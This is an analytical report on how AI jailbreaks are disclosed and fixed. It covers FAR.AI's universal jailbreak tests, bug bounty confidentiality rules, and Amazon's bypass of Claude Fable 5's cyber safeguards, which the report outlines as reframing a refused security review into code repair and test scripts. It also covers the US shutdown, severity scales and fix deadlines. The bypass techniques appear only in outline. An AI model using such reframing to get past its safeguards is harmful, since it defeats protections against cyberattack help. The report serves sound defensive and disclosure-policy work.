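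Grok 4.5 had almost completely resisted Barton-Cooper's template, yet it came last on the leaderboard. Experts had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and found none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four areas the newer model was about as vulnerable as the older one, or more so. These results would be consistent with xAI having strengthened particular defences and left others weak. One failed jailbreak is therefore not proof that a developer has solved the wider problem.

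The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also have limits. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are more expensive but can work better against strong defences. Its automated graders missed about 24 per cent of successful jailbreaks when checked against human judgements, but wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of failures as successes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak, found elsewhere, that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The dollar figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would really cost.

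Developers still differed in November 2026, when Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan's method differs from FAR.AI's, so we can't tell from these figures whether Google has narrowed the gap since July.

FAR.AI sent developers an unredacted copy of its report before publishing on 29 July. It had tested the newest models in the week of 13 July, so their developers had those results for at most 16 days before publication. That is short notice, but the attack's components were already public, and FAR.AI recommended defences that other developers were already using.

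### What Barton-Cooper withheld

Barton-Cooper named the general kinds of technique his jailbreak used and published its success rates for each model. He withheld the template, how its parts fitted together, and the identity of the six parts he had tested separately. AI safety institutes and affected developers could ask for the full version.

He said he published this much mainly because the techniques were already known and the results could help developers and the public see which safeguards were failing. He worried that a skilled attacker might reconstruct the prompt, and that the results would direct attackers to the weakest models. The second risk was modest by then, because FAR.AI had published a similar comparison.

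Withholding the template mainly hinders unskilled attackers, as it did when researchers withheld the suffixes in 2023. Someone with tools like FAR.AI's could spend a few hundred dollars to find another universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the redactions do little harm to defenders, since affected developers could get the missing details privately.

Barton-Cooper also advised safety researchers to check their own tools before releasing them. If a tool makes a model misbehave under controlled conditions, its author should ask how much work it would take to turn it into an attack. He had come close to publishing his own prompt without realising what it could do.

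### When a bug bounty prevents a second warning

A researcher who joins a company's bounty may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which can prevent them from warning other companies. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants in Anthropic's weapons bounty need the company's permission to tell anyone outside the programme about a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers all "prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

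Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT. If she submits it to Anthropic's bounty first, she may need Anthropic's permission to submit it to OpenAI, and vice versa. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider the legal position ambiguous, and they describe no case of a company enforcing such a requirement against someone who warned a rival. But a researcher without a lawyer may decide not to take the risk.

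A researcher could try to warn every company before joining a bounty, but she might give up a reward. She would also have to find another way to reach each company, which Barton-Cooper struggled to do. A researcher whose application is rejected has the same difficulty.

Anthropic's disclosure rules vary by the kind of flaw. In its *Responsible disclosure policy*, Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it separately to each organisation. In its general bug bounty, it supports publication but asks researchers not to tell third parties about a flaw until it gives written permission. In 2026 Anthropic also opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5.

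| Rule | Weapons bounty | Fable 5 cyber programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Non-disclosure agreement | Required | Not required |
| Payment | Offers bounties | None |
| Telling other affected developers | Needs Anthropic's consent | Allowed |
| Publishing | Needs Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Allowed once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |

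The cyber programme's rules let a researcher report a jailbreak to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the same day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want Anthropic to allow the same for other kinds of jailbreak. They attribute the difference to pressure on Anthropic after the US government intervened over Fable 5's hacking abilities. The subject matter may be another reason, because companies can patch software once they know how someone might attack it, but instructions for making a biological weapon stay dangerous after they leak.

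The best reason for confidentiality is that a criminal who learned of a weapons jailbreak before a fix could use it immediately. A jailbreak that no longer works on one model may also still work on another. Both are good reasons to keep the prompt and the model's answers from the public, and to let the researcher privately warn the other affected developers, who can't fix a flaw they don't know about.

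Companies may also have self-interested reasons not to acknowledge a report. A successful universal jailbreak embarrasses a developer that has advertised its safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks might later help someone suing its developer. These reasons are a plausible explanation for some of the silence, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that they explain xAI's.

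Strict agreements can also drive researchers away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questioned why anyone would sign one just to tell a company about its own faults. Some jailbreakers already publish on social media instead, which gives developers no notice. Anthropic has warned that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

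### Why companies turn jailbreak reports away

Anthropic and OpenAI are unusual in having a programme for jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies' disclosure policies and counted how often companies accepted or excluded each kind of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Extracting a model or its parameters | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection, which slips instructions into a model's input | 10 | 4 |
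| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

Companies were most willing to hear about flaws that threatened their own property or their customers' data. Most would have accepted a report like the one about extracting part of OpenAI's models, although that flaw could do far less harm than a weapons jailbreak. The victims of a jailbreak are usually outsiders, so a company can leave the flaw unfixed without harming its customers.

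The companies gave other reasons. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible. The first point makes sense if the aim is to protect users' accounts, but a user might also attack other people with the model's help. The second is a good reason not to promise a complete fix, but Google could still read the report and make the attack less reliable. OpenAI similarly said some model problems "cannot be fixed directly".

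Meta excluded some problems because testers couldn't reproduce them consistently. This concern is reasonable, since a company could waste a lot of time on prompts that work once in a hundred tries.

Legal risk is another obstacle. Two thirds of the policies that mentioned AI promised some protection from legal action, compared with 18 per cent of those that didn't mention AI. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks if the company's programme excludes jailbreaks. Testing for harmful answers can also break a developer's usage rules.

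The study's data end in August 2025, before Barton-Cooper started reporting and before Anthropic opened its cyber programme. Its 11 mentions of jailbreaks are a small sample. A company may also accept reports of problems that its policy doesn't mention. For example, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy didn't mention AI.

### A clearinghouse that would warn everyone at once

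Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose four changes that developers could make immediately:

- Limit non-disclosure agreements to full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could warn governments and other affected developers, and could publish a general account after a fix or a set period.
- Publish the criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert.
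- Accept reports all year and on a wide range of harms, instead of opening a programme for a month or two on one narrow subject.
- Share jailbreaks and defences with other developers regularly, and disclose how much the Frontier Model Forum's members use their channel.

The first change would most directly affect advance notice, and a company could make it without waiting for its competitors. Developers have made some progress on the second. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Forum proposal to rate jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to use.

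In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to take over the work that Barton-Cooper had to do himself. A report would go through these steps:

1. The clearinghouse verifies the researcher's identity and accepts the report under a limited confidentiality agreement.
2. Its staff rate the jailbreak on a common scale, with outside specialists checking the model's answers.
3. They notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies simultaneously, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable attempt at a fix.
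4. Developers share defences through the clearinghouse, for example by pooling data for training classifiers.
5. When the embargo ends, the researcher publishes with credit and receives a reward that the participating developers have funded.
6. The clearinghouse publishes how many jailbreaks it received for each model, how serious they were and how long the fixes took.

This resembles the Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and his co-authors proposed in 2025, but it focuses on dangerous jailbreaks and adds payment and a common rating. FLARE-AI, which can already send a report to CERT/CC, would be a starting point.

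The clearinghouse would have spared Barton-Cooper the search for contacts and given xAI the same notice as Anthropic. But its staff would still have needed to test the template on each developer's models to find out whom to warn. The template worked on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, so those companies would also have needed a way to receive reports. A clearinghouse that signed up only large American companies would leave them out, as the Forum does.

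A clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks and coordinates fixes would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that get models to help with weapons, which criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by not keeping copies of reports, but the clearinghouse would have to keep them at least until the embargo ends. If developers pay for the rewards, they may also press for lower ratings, so the outside specialists would need to be independent of them.

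Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say how long the embargo should be. They argue that some defences can block a whole class of attacks given a few examples, while Google has said that dealing with jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines.

A developer could ignore a clearinghouse as easily as xAI ignored an email, but the clearinghouse would publish how long each developer took to fix its models. For attacks built from known techniques, publishing those times may matter more than the warning itself. Google and xAI could already read about most of the techniques in FAR.AI's tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that defenses were possible.

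## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the 2026 shutdown

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of the cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5, and news of the bypass reached the White House in June 2026, within three days of the model's release. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Barton-Cooper, by contrast, had spent most of a year trying to get developers to act on a jailbreak. Anyone who finds a flaw in a rival's model now has to consider what a government might do with the report.

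### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Amazon was one of the first companies in that programme. It is also a major investor in Anthropic, sells access to Claude through its cloud business and builds its own models.

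The timeline below draws on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and its later post on the model's return. It also uses two press accounts, Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Times are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
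| Between 9 and 12 June | Amazon's researchers find the bypass, and Amazon tells Anthropic |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline |
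| 16 June | Talks in Washington end without agreement |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, because US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone, including ordinary American users, whom the order did not mention.

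### When Anthropic heard, and in what form

Neither company has said publicly when Anthropic received the report. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", and ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* also reports that Anthropic heard first. Amazon was testing the released model, so the warning can't have come before 9 June. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Anthropic therefore had at most three days' warning before the government acted.

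The report was a written research paper. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security, wrote in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic had privately sent her a third party's paper and asked for her opinion. She added that nobody had expected an export order, which suggests that Anthropic was already getting outside advice before the order arrived. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and its letter did not describe the problem, so Anthropic had to work out which report the officials meant.

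Accounts differ on how the government learned of the bypass. Sources at Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned it on a call arranged for another purpose, and that officials then encouraged him to speak to Bessent. According to Axios, Amazon called officials on the Thursday night to share the report. Politico's source, quoted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If Politico's source is right, Amazon was responding to a request, whereas in the other two accounts it chose to tell the government about a flaw in a partner's product before the partner had fixed it.

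Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon called officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. According to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026), Jassy was among several technology leaders who had raised concerns. The reports don't name the others, and they don't establish whether the callers knew how the bypass worked or were only worried about the model in general. If they did know, at least seven companies had the details before Anthropic had a fix.

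### A request to repair code

Moussouris believes she is the only outside expert who has read the paper. By her account, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs. A script that checks whether a flaw is gone has to try to trigger it, so the script can also help an attacker.

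The researchers got around a safeguard, because the model had just refused to look for the flaws. Moussouris says this was not a jailbreak, because defenders need to find, fix and test flaws every day. It is harder to say whether the safeguard was blocking anything dangerous.

Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its post on the model's return, Anthropic argued that Amazon's technique had got past the classifiers only on requests within this margin and had exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos.

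Anthropic's later account somewhat weakens that argument. On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only the discovery of a few minor, previously known flaws. On 30 June, it added that the model had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5 should block, and puts the discovery of flaws that other tools can also find in a lower category. Anthropic's defence is that much weaker models could write the same code.

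### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, a White House adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's side on X on 13 June. He wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined, according to *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass giving people access to a cyberweapon was almost certainly serious.

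In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first refused to do anything because it did not consider the issue real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. An official also described hours of talks early on Friday, but the source close to Anthropic said the 1 p.m. call was the first sign that the government saw a national security threat.

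Anthropic openly opposed withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, so Sacks is probably right that it declined to do so voluntarily. But no developer could train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, and Anthropic's fix took more than two weeks. By Friday afternoon, only withdrawal would have met the deadline. It remains unclear whether Anthropic had turned down a slower repair earlier that day.

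The jailbreak was only part of the government's case. Officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after Anthropic gave access to Mythos to a foreign telecoms company that they linked to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's technique, though it was unclear what evidence the government had. Amazon's report probably triggered a decision that officials were already considering, so this case is weak evidence about how a government would treat an ordinary jailbreak.

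Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised it, and early signers included executives or researchers at Sophos and Nvidia. The signers argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders and did little to stop attackers, who could use other models. Their experience gives the letter some weight, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so they could judge the harm of the shutdown better than the seriousness of the bypass.

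### The same results from other companies' models

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Many less capable models found the same flaws, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the report's one exploit demonstration. In their letter, the security leaders made a similar claim about GPT-5.5, two lines of Claude models and Kimi, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*.

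These tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report were not dangerous in themselves. The flaws were known or planted, and anyone could have used a cheaper model to find them. But Anthropic did not report testing whether the same bypass would have helped Fable 5 find harder flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Stamos said Amazon was not claiming that a user could hand Fable 5 the whole core of the Linux operating system and ask for every security bug. That is reassuring, but it describes the limits of Amazon's claim and doesn't show what else someone could do with the technique.

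Anthropic compared the bypass's output with that of other models, but administration officials were worried about what the next bypass might produce. One official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security because none exceeded the level that Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 gives the same answer to an easy request, because bypassing its safeguards would not expose a model as capable as Mythos. A few days of testing on harder code could have narrowed the disagreement.

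Neither Anthropic's posts nor the press accounts mention a private warning to OpenAI or Moonshot AI. There was less reason for one than in earlier cases. According to Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Kimi found the flaws without any bypass, so Amazon's technique was not a transferable attack in the usual sense, and there was no point in telling OpenAI that its model could help repair code.

A warning would still have helped a developer that was building similar safeguards. A classifier that blocks requests to look for security flaws but allows requests to repair code will have the same gap on any company's model. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they already had a private channel for sharing this kind of information, though there is no public sign that anyone used it.

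Rivals instead learned of the technique from a statement on 12 June, in which Anthropic summarised it in a sentence and disputed its importance. Attackers could read the statement too, and Anthropic did not announce its new classifier until 18 days later, so in effect it published the mechanism before it had a fix. Little harm was likely, because both models were offline by that night and the results were available elsewhere. But the public dispute had ended any chance of an orderly embargo, because Anthropic could hardly argue that the bypass was trivial without explaining what it was.

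### What the fix cost

Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that the few remaining answers lack the detail an attacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic also says the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

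Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The first prediction was wrong if the 99 per cent figure is right, but Anthropic confirmed the second. The new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. After the model returned, she argued in a post for Luta Security that other leading models would find the same bugs anyway, so the restriction mostly burdened people who followed the rules.

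The figure also covers only one technique. OpenAI's first filter against repeated-word attacks stopped the version OpenAI had read about, but Dropbox soon found another that got past the filter. Anthropic has not published a success rate for variations on Amazon's method.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Both sides had argued about whether the bypass was "narrow" or "serious" without agreeing on what either word meant. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common way to rate jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) described the aim as a shared scoring system and a shared playbook for responding.

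Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale soon after Fable 5 returned. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Available tools can already do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
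| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works almost immediately |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If a jailbreak scores zero on capability gain, however, the assessment stops there and the result is CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy the technique is. Otherwise, assessors can raise the provisional level but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if the jailbreak has produced a critical new flaw in widely used software or becomes more dangerous in combination with another finding.

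Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high rating because it gave attackers something new. A jailbreak used to find Log4Shell today would be rated CJS-0, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

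By the same reasoning, a rating can go out of date during an embargo. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by roughly four to seven months, so a capability that only one model has in January may be widely available by July. The score on the fourth axis, discoverability, can rise instead. It is zero while a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak secret, but rises to the maximum if the jailbreak leaks. The parties to an embargo would therefore need to rate the attack again after a leak or rediscovery, and again before publication.

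If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's bypass scores zero for capability gain and the assessment ends at CJS-0. An official who thought the bypass could give access to Mythos's full abilities would score it near the top. The scale alone can't settle this disagreement, but it narrows it to capability gain, which both sides can test by running the same tasks on other models.

### The Forum's proposal, and what a scale can settle

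In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system. Ferreira compares it to CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which software companies use to rate the severity of flaws. The proposal's three factors closely match the first three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's version has a better chance of becoming a standard because OpenAI supplied a statement for it, whereas Anthropic did not list OpenAI among the companies drafting its framework.

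Software has had this kind of score for two decades, but companies still need other methods to decide what to do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in CVSS and two alternatives, EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which uses a series of questions to help a company decide how quickly to act. For a jailbreak that affects several developers, something like SSVC may be more useful than a number, because the finder's main problem is deciding whom to warn and when.

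Anthropic's draft does little to answer that question because it measures how many tasks a jailbreak works on, but not how many developers' models. A jailbreak that works only on Claude could therefore receive the same rating as one that works on every leading model, even though the second requires warning many more developers.

The first axis could even understate the danger of a transferable attack, because capability gain depends on what widely available tools, including other AI models, can already do. Suppose a new jailbreak gets five leading models to write equally dangerous exploits. Each developer could rate the jailbreak CJS-0, arguing that its own model gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other four. An assessor can avoid this by comparing the jailbroken model with what the others provide when their safeguards are working. Anthropic's draft doesn't specify this comparison,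 and the partners should settle the question before they agree on a standard.

Once those gaps are closed, companies could attach duties to each level. For example, a High or Critical rating might require the finder or the first developer to warn every maker of a comparable model within a day, while a Low-rated jailbreak would be reported only to the developer whose safeguard had failed. So far, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind and to have a team watch its reporting channels around the clock, but neither promise involves telling competitors.

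Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in AI Frontiers that developers grade reports on their own models and have an incentive to play them down. Under the appeals process they propose, a developer could overrule an independent expert only if its leadership signed off, and would have to include such cases in its published statistics. Their concern applies here because officials already thought Anthropic was dismissing the problem. A CJS-0 verdict from Anthropic on 12 June would not have reassured them, but one from CAISI might have.

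### Telling a government

Warning a government serves a different purpose from warning a developer, because a government usually can't repair the model but can protect the systems that criminals might attack and order a company to act. The US government's response team learned of the Spectre flaws only on the day they were published. The Fable 5 case shows the opposite risk, that senior officials hear of a flaw before anyone has agreed how serious it is.

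*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had already proposed a clearinghouse for evidence that a model could do something dangerous. Developers and outside testers would report to a coordinator, which would assess the evidence and pass important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to prepare defences. The proposal mainly concerns capabilities, not jailbreaks, but in a case like Fable 5, where only the safeguards keep the public from using the capability, a jailbreak gives them access to it. In June 2026 a coordinator could have checked Amazon's paper before it reached a cabinet member.

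Anthropic made several new commitments to the US government when the controls ended:

- It will give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before release.
- When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly and notify the appropriate officials.
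- It will share its new safeguards so that the government can test them independently.
- It will provide its reports on threats before publishing them.
- It will take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse created by the executive order of 2 June.

The promise to notify officials is the most relevant to advance notice, but Anthropic set no threshold for what counts as "significant" and no deadline. A severity scale could supply both, perhaps by requiring notice within a day for anything rated High. The commitments are also one-sided, since they don't say what the government will do with a report, whom it may tell or how long it will give the company to respond. Anthropic asked for those limits in general terms when it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

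It isn't clear whether the new clearinghouse will handle jailbreaks. In June, Axios expected it to sort through reports of jailbreaks, prompt injections and other threats to AI models. By 17 July the White House had launched a clearinghouse, which Luta Security describes as coordinating scans, checking findings and deciding what to fix first in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That system is mainly for software flaws, including the many that AI models now find. Reports of failed model safeguards need different expertise and usually go to different people.

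The choice of recipient matters as much as the speed. CERT/CC has government sponsors but can't order a company to withdraw a product, so a developer can speak to it fairly freely. CAISI has the technical skill to judge a jailbreak, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5. The CNAS proposal to send jailbreaks to CAISI and the National Security Agency came out on 26 June, while the model was still offline. Both agencies are well qualified, but a company following the news that month might reasonably ask for a written promise that technical staff would confirm a report before anyone used it as grounds for a ban.

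### Are companies now more willing to share?

Some experts expected the order to make companies more secretive. *'It's not a jailbreak'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, thought developers might become less willing to discuss possible flaws with the government and might keep more models to themselves. Anthropic had warned officials about Mythos's hacking abilities and given them early access to the model, and this openness seemed to Murphy to have backfired.

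The order also gives companies a reason to be careful with one another. A developer that privately describes a flaw to a competitor now has to consider that the competitor may tell the government, which may act within a day. Amazon was an unusually close partner, with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, and its report still contributed to a shutdown. One Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking about having "snitched". There is no evidence that any company reported Fable 5 to harm a rival, but a company that wanted to do so has now seen how effective such a report could be. This seems to strengthen the Forum's argument for keeping exchanges between companies separate from reports to regulators.

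But the companies' later behaviour partly contradicts the pessimists. Within three weeks of the order, Anthropic was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, opening a programme for reports of cyber jailbreaks and promising the government more information. The Forum followed with its rating proposal in November. A person familiar with the events told Axios that the order amounted to a licensing system and that companies would not defy the White House. If so, companies will share what the government asks for even if they don't trust it.

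These public steps are easier to observe than the private ones Murphy worried about. Outsiders can't count the warnings that a company's lawyers decided not to send, and the Forum doesn't publish how many warnings its members exchange. The episode probably made developers more willing to accept reports about their own models and to tell officials about flaws they have already fixed. It gave them no new reason to tell a competitor about a flaw they haven't fixed, and the speed of the government's response is a good reason to wait. Sharing early would be less risky for a developer if the government committed to a minimum period for testing and repair, with an exception for attacks already causing serious harm.

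## How long a fix window should be

Developers or governments that promise one another time for testing and repair have to decide how many days to allow. Several standard deadlines exist for software, ranging from 14 to 90 days, and in November 2026 two organisations that find many software flaws announced that they would shorten theirs. These deadlines are all for bugs in code, so some of the reasoning behind them doesn't apply to jailbreaks.

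### Default deadlines for software

CERT/CC has used a 45-day deadline since 9 October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). It considers 45 days hard enough for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter deadline would help. It also rejects waiting until a fix exists, because finders who see no progress often release the details themselves to force the company to act. Companies can get more time when the fix requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

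Google's Project Zero chose a 90-day deadline after its researchers had spent more than a decade letting software companies set the date. Under that approach, many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). By July 2025, companies had fixed all but 95 of 2,131 flaws within the deadline. One company's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years. This is good evidence that deadlines change behaviour, although some companies may simply have put Project Zero's reports ahead of other people's.

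A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. From 2021, Project Zero therefore waited another 30 days before publishing the details if the company met the deadline. In July 2025 it also began a trial of early announcements (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero names the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. The announcements are mainly for firms that build on someone else's product. A phone maker that sees one about a chip can ask the chip maker when to expect a fix. Willis accepted that some companies would get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they could repair.

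An announcement such as "We reported a flaw in Gemini on 1 March" would suit a jailbreak better than the limited notices that FIRST recommends, because those also describe the worst that could happen. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the announcement, but a cloud host or a bank that uses Gemini could ask Google what to prepare for. It would help a rival developer less, since they would still need the details to build a defence.

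### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Project Zero changed its policy again on 13 November 2026. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) explained that attackers can now use language models to work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero now publishes 90 days after the report, even if the fix arrives much earlier. It will cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

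Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter deadlines for the software flaws that Anthropic reports to others. From January 2027, the company will publish high-severity and critical flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, instead of 90. If attackers are already using a flaw, both organisations allow seven days.

Both also argue that rediscovery is becoming more likely, because if one AI model can find a bug, another can too. Anthropic says it sees this happening more often but gives no figures. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes an extreme case from spring 2026. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim had agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a flaw called Dirty Frag, but others who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours.

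Some open-source developers doubt that embargoes on such flaws are worth the trouble. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Dahlman, 2026) notes that the mailing lists where they coordinate fixes already limit embargoes to 14 days. In a message from the same discussion, quoted by Tarreau (2026), Jacob Bachmeyer argued that developers should treat any flaw found with a language model as "already publicly known". That goes too far as a general rule, since a flaw that others could find is less dangerous than one that attackers already know about. But his argument is a good reason to ask how the finder discovered a flaw before agreeing to a long embargo.

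Many companies can't yet meet a 30-day deadline. As of 3 November, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 57 flaws that had been reported and fixed in 2026. The median fix took 42 days, and only 19 of the 57 took 30 days or less. The volunteers behind FreeType, a font library, needed four days at most, while the graphics chip designer Imagination needed between 84 and 101. These figures leave out reports that were still open, so fixes probably take longer overall. Silvanovich cited such delays as a reason for shortening the deadline in stages. Companies had warned that an immediate cut would expose users, and that firms with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

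### What counts as a fix for a jailbreak

A developer that runs its own model can usually respond fastest by updating a safety classifier. OpenAI took five days to widen its filter against repeated-word attacks, and Anthropic announced its new classifier for Fable 5 in June 2026, within 18 days of the shutdown. Changing the model itself is slower. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is so expensive that its refusals often lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. Removing dangerous knowledge generally means waiting for a new model.

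A fix window for a hosted model should be long enough for a classifier update, but it needn't cover retraining. A developer short of time is most likely to rush the check of how many ordinary requests the new classifier blocks, and if the classifier blocks too many, customers can't get those requests answered.

Jailbreak fixes are usually partial, so the finder and the developer may disagree about whether a fix is finished. Project Zero has a milder version of this problem, and Silvanovich writes that the team often exchanged several messages with a company to agree on whether a bug was fixed. The team will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the publication date. Someone who finds a jailbreak could also set a date, then publish the attack's success rate on each model before and after the update, without having to declare any model fixed.

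### Blocking a class of attacks from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a classifier update can be quick. The paper tests how well a developer can block a new type of jailbreak after seeing only a few successful examples, rather than trying to build a defence that resists every jailbreak.

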